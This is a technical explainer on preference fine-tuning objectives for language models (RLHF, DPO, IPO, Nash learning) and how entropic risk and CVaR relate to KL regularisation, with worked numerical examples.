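# Risk-sensitive and entropy-regularised preference optimisation for language models

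## What does preference fine-tuning optimise, and what does an average leave out?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people (or another model) which is better, and adjust the model so that its answers win more of these comparisons. The standard methods maximise an average, either of a learned score or of comparisons won, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Risk-sensitive methods, most of which date from 2025 and 2026, replace some part of that average with a quantity that gives more weight to rare bad outcomes.

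### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers call the language model a policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The model before preference tuning is the reference policy, π_ref. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser).

Different judges might choose differently, so *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as a random draw from a preference probability p(y ≻ y′|x), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ for that prompt. This probability is already an average over judges, so a value of 0.7 can mean either that seven people in ten firmly prefer y or that everybody leans slightly towards it.

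Most methods add an assumption about where these probabilities come from. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a single number, its reward r(x, y), and lets the preference probability depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

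Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is large whenever the rejected response has the higher score. They then tune the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) justifies the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and that without a penalty the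 policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is short. As Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, show in a slightly more general form, the objective for one prompt equals −β KL(π ‖ π\*) plus a term that does not depend on π, so it is largest when π equals π\*. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. If one response leads another by 1 unit of reward, tuning with β = 1 multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7, and tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

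Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. RLHF avoids computing it by sampling responses, scoring them and updating the policy to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Fitting the policy directly from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. One solves the closed form for the reward, which gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference of two rewards matters there, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

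$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Each logarithm measures how much tuning has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Multiplied by β, it acts as an implicit reward. The difference between the two rewards is the preferred response's margin over the rejected one. σ turns that margin into a predicted preference probability, and −log σ is the usual penalty for giving low probability to the judge's actual choice. The expectation averages this penalty over the dataset.

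Each gradient step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The weight is close to 1 for pairs the policy orders wrongly and close to 0 for pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that several groups have observed this in practice and constructs a small example. The equivalence with RLHF also requires a model flexible enough to represent π\* exactly. When the model is less flexible, Ji and colleagues argue, DPO tends to spread probability across all the good answers and the region between them, while RLHF concentrates it on the main ones.

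Azar and colleagues identified a different weakness. If y beats y′ in every comparison in the data, the Bradley-Terry reward gap must be infinite, and the optimal policy gives y′ probability zero whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore has no effect just when it is needed. This can easily happen when each pair has few labels. If judges prefer y 80% of the time, three independent judges will all prefer it about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in RLHF avoid the worst of this problem because in practice they underfit such data.

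Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley-Terry reward and maximises the preference probability itself. The policy plays against a fixed distribution μ of opposing responses:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The solution has the same closed form as before, with the win rate of y against μ in the place of the reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent stays bounded. The matching loss on a dataset of pairs, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets it out (with τ for β), is

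$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The two logarithms are the same as in DPO, but here the difference between them, the winner's lead, has a target of 1/(2β). The square penalises a lead that is too large as well as one that is too small. The target contains a half because every pair counts in both directions. The lead should be 1/β in one direction and 0 in the other, and the best compromise is halfway between. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out a drawback of using the same target for every pair: relative to DPO, it strengthens the training signal on pairs where the true difference is slight and weakens it where the difference is large.

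In an example with two responses, the reference policy gives both equal probability, the data cover both orders of the pair, and β = 0.1. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, DPO's optimum favours it by about a million to one, and IPO's by about 20 to one. If all judges prefer it, DPO's odds are infinite and IPO's are about 148 to one. Because β scales a log-odds in DPO and a probability in IPO, the same value does not give the same strength of regularisation in both. The relevant comparison is therefore between DPO's infinite odds and IPO's finite odds when the judges all agree.

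### Preferences that no reward can represent

A reward puts all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how best to spend a Sunday. Response A suggests going outdoors, B reading a book, and C watching television. A population may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give numbers for such a cycle. The Sunday labels come from three equally large groups. One always prefers A to B, one always prefers B to C, one always prefers C to A, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. Across the population, each of these preferences has probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce the same figures, so the cycle can occur even if every individual is consistent.

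A Bradley-Terry reward would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. With equal data on every pair, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. The fit is also sensitive to small changes in group size. If the A-over-B group shrinks to 31.3% of the population and the others grow to 34.3% each, B has a slightly higher reward than the other two. A policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty then answers B every time, although roughly two thirds of judges prefer A to B. If the A-over-B group instead grows slightly beyond a third, the same procedure produces A every time.

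### The preference game

Munos and colleagues' alternative is to keep the pairwise probabilities and treat tuning as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. For one prompt the payoffs form a matrix P, with a row for each response and a column for each opposing response. For the Sunday cycle,

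$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/2 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 1/3 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probabilities that y beats y′ and that y′ beats y sum to one, so every entry of P + Pᵀ is one. If the players use policies π₁ and π₂, the first wins with probability V(π₁, π₂) = π₁ᵀPπ₂ and the second with probability 1 − V(π₁, π₂).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The game is symmetric, so there is an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy π\*. That policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, because it scores exactly 50% against itself and, by the definition of equilibrium, no other policy scores more than that against it. In the Sunday game, π\* gives each answer a probability of one third. With the slightly unequal groups, the probabilities change only a little, to 34.3% for A and B and 31.3% for C,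 whereas the reward-maximising policy switches from always giving one answer to always giving another.

Language-model methods keep the KL penalty here too and apply it to both players:

$$V_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \pi_1^\top P\,\pi_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Against a fixed opponent π₂, player 1 faces an ordinary KL-penalised problem in which the reward of response y is its win rate (Pπ₂)_y. The closed form applies again, and the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) exp((Pπ₂)_y/β). Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write this in terms of logits, the numbers θ_y for which π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). Because P plus its transpose is constant, player 2's best reply has the same form, and one policy can serve for both. The regularised equilibrium, or quantal response equilibrium,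 is the policy that is its own best reply:

$$\theta^* = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{P\,\pi_{\theta^*}}{\beta}.$$

Munos and colleagues proved that exactly one such policy exists for any positive β. The equation is IPO's closed form with the fixed opponent μ replaced by the policy itself. Because the policy appears on both sides, the mirror-descent and extragradient learners have to find it by iteration.

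Liu and colleagues stress that, with the penalty, the equilibrium no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every opponent. As β grows, the equilibrium approaches the reference policy. If the reference policy in the Sunday game answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, an opponent who always answers C beats it 62% of the time.

### Equal averages, unequal tails

The expected reward, the expected win rate and the game's payoff are all expectations, so very different policies can have the same value. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in their work on risk-averse preference games, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They point out that a policy that wins on average but occasionally produces something catastrophic can have the same objective value as one that never does.

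Ten prompts are enough for an illustration. Two tuned models each play against the reference policy.

| | Win rate on prompts 1–9 | Win rate on prompt 10 | Average over ten | Average over the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 60% each | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven model | 65% each | 15% | 60% | 40% |

If prompt 10 comes from someone asking about a possible overdose, few people would call these models equally good, even though their average scores are the same. A change that adds one point on each of the other nine prompts and takes eight points off prompt 10 would even raise the average. The KL penalty does not specifically protect against this, because it is also an average over prompts, and it measures distance from the reference policy, not how badly a response turns out.

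The difference between the models disappears again when we look at single comparisons. Each comparison ends in a win or a loss, and pooled over all ten prompts, each model has 60% wins and 40% losses. Any function of those pooled results has the same value for both models, however heavily it weights bad outcomes. The models differ only when we average over judges, opponents and the model's own random responses *within* each prompt and then compare the prompts. Anyone who replaces an average with a risk measure must therefore specify which of four averages they mean. Horwitz and colleagues write a version of the IPO loss with a separate place for each.

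| The average runs over | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A topic or type of request on which the model does badly |
| Responses | An occasional terrible answer to a prompt that usually gets a good one |
| Judges (single annotators, or groups of users) | An answer that most people like and a minority finds unacceptable |
| Opponents | A rival answer that reliably beats the model's |

The effect of averaging over opponents is the hardest to see. IPO scores a response by its mean win rate against responses sampled from μ, so the choice of μ can decide which response ranks first. Suppose response D beats both E and F, but only 51% of the time, while E beats F 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, counting 50% for a response against itself, D's mean win rate is 51% and E's is 66%, so IPO ranks E first even though D beats it head to head. D ranks first only if F makes up less than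 about 2% of the sampled opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that for every fixed sampling distribution there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank first a response that beats every other. This cannot happen when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, because IPO then keeps the right order under any sampling distribution. Whether E is the wrong choice in the example is debatable, because it loses to D very narrowly and beats F by a wide margin, but averaging favours E without making that choice explicit.

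A Nash equilibrium policy has an average win rate of at least 50% against even the worst opposing policy. That average is taken over prompts, judges and sampled responses, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still have the uneven model's failure on prompt 10.

The effect of replacing an average with a risk measure depends on which of the four averages is replaced. In Horwitz and colleagues' loss, risk over judges or opponents changes the term Pπ in the fixed-point equation and so moves the equilibrium. Risk over prompts or over the sampled response pairs leaves each prompt's fixed point unchanged and affects only the course of training. A model that could choose its answer to each prompt separately would gain nothing from extra weight on prompt 10, because it would already be doing its best there. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so the extra weight matters to the extent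 that doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another.

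## What is an entropic risk measure, and how is it related to KL regularisation?

A risk measure turns an uncertain payoff into one number, as the mean does, but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The payoff can be a reward, or the probability that a response is preferred to a randomly drawn opponent. Work on language models mostly uses two risk measures, entropic risk and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), both from mathematical finance. Entropic risk is closely related to the KL penalty because the same exponential average appears in both, with opposite signs in the exponent.

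### Entropic risk

For a payoff X and a risk aversion λ > 0, the entropic value is

$$U_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big].$$

The exponential maps low payoffs to large values and high payoffs to small ones, the expectation averages these values, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of payoff. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) interpret U_λ(X) in economic terms as the guaranteed payment that someone with utility −exp(−λx) for a payoff x would value equally with the gamble X.

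Take two responses to one prompt. Judges prefer response A with probability 0.6 against every opponent. They prefer response B with probability 1.0 against half of the opponents and 0.2 against the other half. Both have an average win rate of 0.6. A's payoff never varies, so its entropic value is 0.6 for every λ. For B at λ = 5,

$$U_5(B) = -\tfrac15 \log\!\big(\tfrac12 e^{-5} + \tfrac12 e^{-1}\big) \approx 0.335.$$

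The opponents that usually beat B count e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much in this average as the ones that always lose to it.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the opponents stay fixed and β = 0.1. The closed form for KL-penalised tuning reweights each response by exp(value/β), so the odds of A over B become exp((0.6 − 0.335)/0.1) ≈ 14, and A's probability rises from 50% to about 93%. Tuning on the mean instead would have left it at 50%.

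| λ | Entropic value of B | Mean minus (λ/2) × variance for B | A's share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.520 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.200 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.269 | −0.200 | 96% |
| very large | 0.200 | no limit | 98% |

The third column comes from expanding the logarithm for small λ:

$$U_\lambda(X) = \mathbb{E}[X] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X) + \frac{\lambda^2}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}X)^3\big] - \dots$$

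U_λ approaches the mean payoff as λ goes to 0 and the worst payoff as λ grows, because the worst payoff then dominates the exponential average. If the worst payoff has probability q, U_λ for large λ is roughly that payoff plus log(1/q)/λ, which is why B's value at λ = 10 is still 0.269 rather than its worst payoff of 0.2.

Entropic risk is often described as a variance penalty, which is exact for a Gaussian payoff because all the terms after the variance vanish, but can mislead for win rates. The third term depends on the distribution's skew, and a long lower tail makes it negative. The uneven model from the ten-prompt illustration has such a tail because of prompt 10. At λ = 5, the variance formula gives 0.544 for this model, but its true entropic value is 0.500. The steady model has 0.600 under both.

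λ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying λ by ten. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which large losses let even a small λ reverse the preferred action. An agent can take a safe action that earns nothing, or a risky one that earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance each time of trapping it in a state that costs 10 per step for ever. With future payoffs discounted by 10% per step, the trap is worth −100. The ordinary expected value favours the risky action, 0.917 against 0.826. With a risk parameter of only 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0.

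The choice of payoff matters just as much. As before, single comparisons don't distinguish the steady model from the uneven one. If X is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, A and B both have an entropic value of 0.181 at λ = 5. The measure separates them only when it is applied to the win rates against each opponent.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR with tail fraction α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The last column of the ten-prompt table was CVaR with α = 0.2. For response B, CVaR is 0.2 at any α up to one half. It then rises as the tail includes more of the easy opponents, reaching 0.467 at α = 0.75 and the mean of 0.6 at α = 1. Some papers write 1 − α for the same fraction, so their "95% CVaR" is the average over the worst 5%.

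Value at risk, an older measure, gives only the boundary of the tail. Föllmer and Weber (2015) criticise it in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* because losses beyond that boundary can be very large without changing the measure. For the uneven model, the boundary of the worst 20% is a win rate of 65%, so value at risk would rate it above the steady model and take no account of prompt 10.

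CVaR looks awkward to optimise, since changing the policy changes which outcomes fall in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed a technique that finds the threshold and optimises CVaR in a single problem. For payoffs, it rests on the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{z}\Big\{\, z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

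The number z is a candidate threshold. Raising z increases the first term, but it also increases the average shortfall below z, which the formula multiplies by 1/α. The best z lies at the boundary of the tail. Training can therefore update z as a parameter alongside the policy.

CVaR ignores outcomes above the threshold. If B beat its easy opponents only 70% of the time, CVaR at α = 0.5 would still be 0.2, and doing better against them would not raise the objective. With entropic risk, improving any outcome raises the objective, although at high λ the gain from improving good outcomes is tiny.

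Both CVaR and the entropic measure give little weight to very rare disasters unless their parameters are set for events that rare. Suppose a response has payoff 1 except in one case in a thousand, when it has payoff 0. CVaR is 0 at α = 0.001 but 0.98 at α = 0.05. The entropic value is 0.97 at λ = 5, 0.69 at λ = 10 and 0.35 at λ = 20. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, an event with probability ε starts to matter when λ approaches log(1/ε), which is about 7 here. The risk also has to be estimated from samples that may contain no such events, in which case the usual estimate of entropic risk is too optimistic.

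### Shared properties and conflicting signs

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) started the axiomatic study of risk measures in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They listed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Föllmer and Schied (2002) introduced the wider class of convex risk measures in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*. Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, while CVaR is both. Convex risk measures have three defining properties, stated here in terms of a value U, where higher is better.

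Monotonicity means that if X is at least as good as Y in every case, then U(X) ≥ U(Y). The mean minus a multiple of the variance violates this. With λ = 10, that formula gives B a value of −0.2, which is lower than the 0 it gives a response that loses every comparison.

Translation invariance means that U(X + c) = U(X) + c for any constant c. Adding the same amount to every response's payoff therefore leaves the tuned policy unchanged, as the normalising constant cancels it. In preference games, this property also helps relate the two players' payoffs, because one player's win probability is one minus the other's.

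The third property is concavity of the value, or equivalently convexity of the risk. For any weight t between 0 and 1,

$$U(tX + (1-t)Y) \;\ge\; t\,U(X) + (1-t)\,U(Y).$$

In finance this expresses the benefit of diversification. Let response B′ be the mirror image of B, strong against the opponents that B struggles with and weak against the rest. A policy that gives B and B′ half the time each wins 60% of the time against every opponent, so it is worth 0.6, while each response alone is worth 0.335. But this benefit appears only if one averages over the policy before applying the risk measure. Horwitz and colleagues compute the risk of each response first and then average over the policy, so in their objective the mixture is worth only 0.335.

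Positive homogeneity, U(cX) = c U(X) for c > 0, separates the two classes. CVaR has this property, so rescaling the rewards never changes the ranking of policies under CVaR. Entropic risk instead satisfies U_λ(cX) = c U_{cλ}(X). Föllmer and Weber regard homogeneity as questionable in finance because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any scale.

The signs in the entropic formula depend on whether it is written for payoffs or losses. In their 2008 survey *Convex and coherent risk measures*, Föllmer and Schied define the risk ρ of a payoff as the capital that would make it acceptable, so ρ falls as the payoff improves. Sadana and colleagues start from losses instead. The table gives the formula in each convention, and this report uses the first row throughout.

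| Convention | Entropic formula | Effect of adding c | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a payoff X | −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)] | adds c | concave |
| Risk of a payoff X (Föllmer and Schied) | (1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)] | subtracts c | convex |
| Risk of a loss L = −X (Sadana and colleagues) | (1/λ) log E[exp(λL)] | adds c | convex |

Specialists also mix these conventions. Föllmer and Schied's survey gives CVaR as a value in one formula and as a risk in the next. Horwitz and colleagues' definition of a convex risk measure takes its monotonicity from the second row and its translation rule from the third. No function can satisfy both, because a guaranteed payoff of 1 would have to score no higher than a guaranteed payoff of 0 and also exactly 1 higher. Their CVaR example follows the first row, so the natural fix is to read their measure as a value and "convex" as "concave".

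Entropic risk also has a property that CVaR lacks. Taking the entropic value within each group of outcomes, and then the entropic value of those results with the same λ, gives the entropic value of all the outcomes pooled, because the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm. Föllmer and Schied discuss this property for risks that unfold over time, where it means that a ranking made today agrees with the one made tomorrow. They report that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of payoffs, only the entropic family (with the mean and the worst case as its limits) has this property.

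The same cancellation causes a problem for preference data. A developer who applies λ = 5 to the judges' verdicts and again to the opponents, hoping for double protection, gets only a single entropic value of the pooled wins and losses. That value is 0.181 for both A and B, so it doesn't show the distinction that motivated the measure.

### The Gibbs identity in both directions

The link between entropic risk and the KL penalty is an identity named after Gibbs, or after Donsker and Varadhan. Let P be a reference distribution, Q any other distribution on the same outcomes, and f any bounded function. Then

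$$\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{f}\big] = \max_{Q}\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \big\}.$$

The proof is the argument behind the closed form for the tuned policy, in general notation. Write Z for E_P[exp(f)] and define a reweighted distribution Q\* = P exp(f)/Z. Substituting log Q\* = log P + f − log Z into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] + \log Z,$$

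which rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the right side is largest at Q = Q\*, where it equals log Z.

For the first direction, let P be the reference policy, let Q be the policy π under training, and set f = r/β. Multiplying by β gives

$$\max_\pi\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

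The left side is the maximum value of the standard RLHF objective. The right side is the entropic formula with λ = −1/β, which means negative risk aversion. Standard tuning is therefore risk-seeking when viewed as a valuation of the reference policy's rewards. For example, one reference policy might always get a reward of 0.6, while another gets 1.0 half the time and 0.2 the other half. With β = 0.1, the maximum is 0.6 for the first and 0.93 for the second, where the tuned policy can learn to give only the good responses. As β falls to 0, the maximum approaches the best reward the reference policy can produce, and as β grows, it falls towards the average reward. It never drops below that average, so no setting of β makes the objective risk-averse in this sense.

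For the second direction, set f = −λX and multiply by −1/λ. The change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$U_\lambda(X) = -\frac1\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big] = \min_{Q}\Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The entropic value is thus the worst average payoff that an adversary can arrange by shifting probability between outcomes, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from P. A high λ weakens this penalty. Entropic risk is distributionally robust in the sense that it guards against the true distribution differing somewhat from P.

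For response B at λ = 5, the worst distribution raises the share of difficult opponents from 50% to 98%. B's average win rate falls to 0.214, and the penalty adds back 0.121, giving the 0.335 computed earlier.

CVaR has a similar form but restricts the adversary differently. Föllmer and Schied show that it is the lowest average payoff over all distributions that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The adversary incurs no penalty up to that cap and cannot exceed it. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double the share of difficult opponents to 100%, which gives B a value of 0.2.

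Both directions can appear in one objective. With a fixed opponent distribution μ,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[p(y\succ y')] + \tfrac1\lambda \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu)\big\}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The A/B example solved this problem. Tuning can take advantage of spread across responses by selecting the better ones, but spread across opponents or judges is a hazard because the model cannot choose which of them it will face. The name "entropic" adds to the confusion. It refers to the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the adversary's distribution and the original one, not to the randomness of the policy. An entropy-regularised method can be risk-neutral, and an entropic-risk method can produce a policy that almost always gives the same answer.

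### A robust method on the optimistic side

This distinction matters for claims of robustness. Robust optimisation searches the distributions within some KL distance of a reference for the one on which the model does worst, whereas DPO's objective searches for the policy with the highest reward, which is the optimistic direction of the identity. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that DPO already performs distributionally robust optimisation, because its objective searches over all policies within some KL distance η of the reference policy.

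Their experiments fit that reading. They derive β = √(Var(r)/2η), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, so a larger search radius η goes with a smaller β. They then deliberately made the reference policy worse by training it on poor responses. The best β fell as the share of poor responses rose, and with a reference trained entirely on poor film reviews, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. This is useful advice for choosing β, but it doesn't require a worst-case argument, because there is less reason to stay near a worse reference policy.

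Wu and colleagues' new method, Dr. DPO, addresses a different problem, that of pairs whose labels are the wrong way round. Write h for the log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice in a pair, the quantity that DPO averages. Dr. DPO minimises

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big].$$

By the identity, this is the same as maximising the average of h when the dataset can also be reweighted, subject to a KL penalty. The reweighting therefore favours pairs that the model already predicts well. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 in one pair and 0.1 in another, DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is nine times as large for the second pair. In Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, the two gradients are equal, and as β′ grows the method approaches DPO.

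Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against worst-case pairs, but a worst-case method would increase the weight of the second pair. Reducing its weight is sensible if surprising labels are mostly mistakes. If they are rare, serious cases or the honest judgements of a minority, the method gives less weight to the data that a risk-averse developer wants to emphasise. The loss treats both situations the same way, so the developer has to know which one applies.

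### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

The KL penalty itself combines two different pressures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The entropy H(π) = −Σ π log π measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π log π_ref is large when the policy gives responses that the reference policy finds improbable. Penalising KL with strength β therefore rewards spread and penalises unfamiliar responses, both with weight β. Two groups independently proposed separate weights, here β_H for entropy and β_C for cross-entropy:

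$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \beta_H\,H(\pi) - \beta_C\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Gibbs identity solves this as well. One treats r + β_C log π_ref as the reward and uses a uniform reference distribution, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta_C/\beta_H}\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta_H\big).$$

In the DPO loss, the change multiplies the log-probabilities of the trained policy by β_H and those of the reference policy by β_C. The new optimum is the ordinary one for strength β_C, raised to the power β_C/β_H and renormalised. The ratio T = β_H/β_C acts as a temperature on whole responses, flattening the distribution when T is above 1 and sharpening it when T is below 1.

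If every response has the same reward, the ordinary penalty leaves the reference policy unchanged, but using separate weights changes it. For example, at T = 2, a reference policy that splits 80 to 20 between two answers moves to 67 to 33, even though the data contain no preference.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, raise T to counter the loss of variety in tuned models. Their diagnosis starts with how DPO exaggerates disagreement among judges. With a neutral reference policy, DPO turns an 80% preference into odds of 4^(1/β) to one, or about a million to one at β = 0.1. Their method, soft preference learning, changes the exponent to 1/β_H. The odds fall to about 1,000 to one at β_H = 0.2 and to 4 to one at β_H = 1, where the policy reproduces the judges' split.

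Reproducing that split is desirable only if the disagreement is real. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dataset they train on, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Where it is noise, exaggerating the majority view removes errors, as a majority vote would. They found that intermediate values of β_H worked best.

They mainly compare their method with the usual way to get variety, raising the sampling temperature of each token after training. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with token temperature in all nine pairings. It also did better in six of the nine against DPO with samplers that exclude improbable tokens. In a story-writing example, DPO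 at a token temperature of 1.4 broke down into non-words and fragments of code, while their model at T = 2 varied the characters and stayed mostly readable.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way a temperature on whole responses preserves their order, so that the best response stays the most probable. That cannot be the full explanation, because bad responses can still become more probable in total. Suppose one good response has probability 90% and a thousand bad ones share the other 10% equally. At T = 2, the good response is still the most probable single response, but the bad ones together now have 91%. The formula therefore predicts a lot of nonsense at high T. A more likely reason it doesn't appear is that training adjusts the model only on pairs of readable responses, so the model never fully reaches the theoretical optimum.

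On mathematics, the value of variety depended on how many attempts the model had. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems from the GSM8K set of school mathematics, with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised token temperature, and it matched DPO's result with 84 attempts. The test used 200 problems from each dataset, so the smaller gap is at most eight problems. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's confidence less accurate than before tuning. Raising T made it more accurate than the original model's, with little change in the share of correct answers.

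Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same loss in the opposite direction. They argue that the KL penalty can preserve too much spread. When they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks by minimising the KL divergence, the curve could cover both peaks and put probability in the valley between them. With T = 0.6, it covered only one peak. Their method, H-DPO, therefore mostly uses T slightly below 1.

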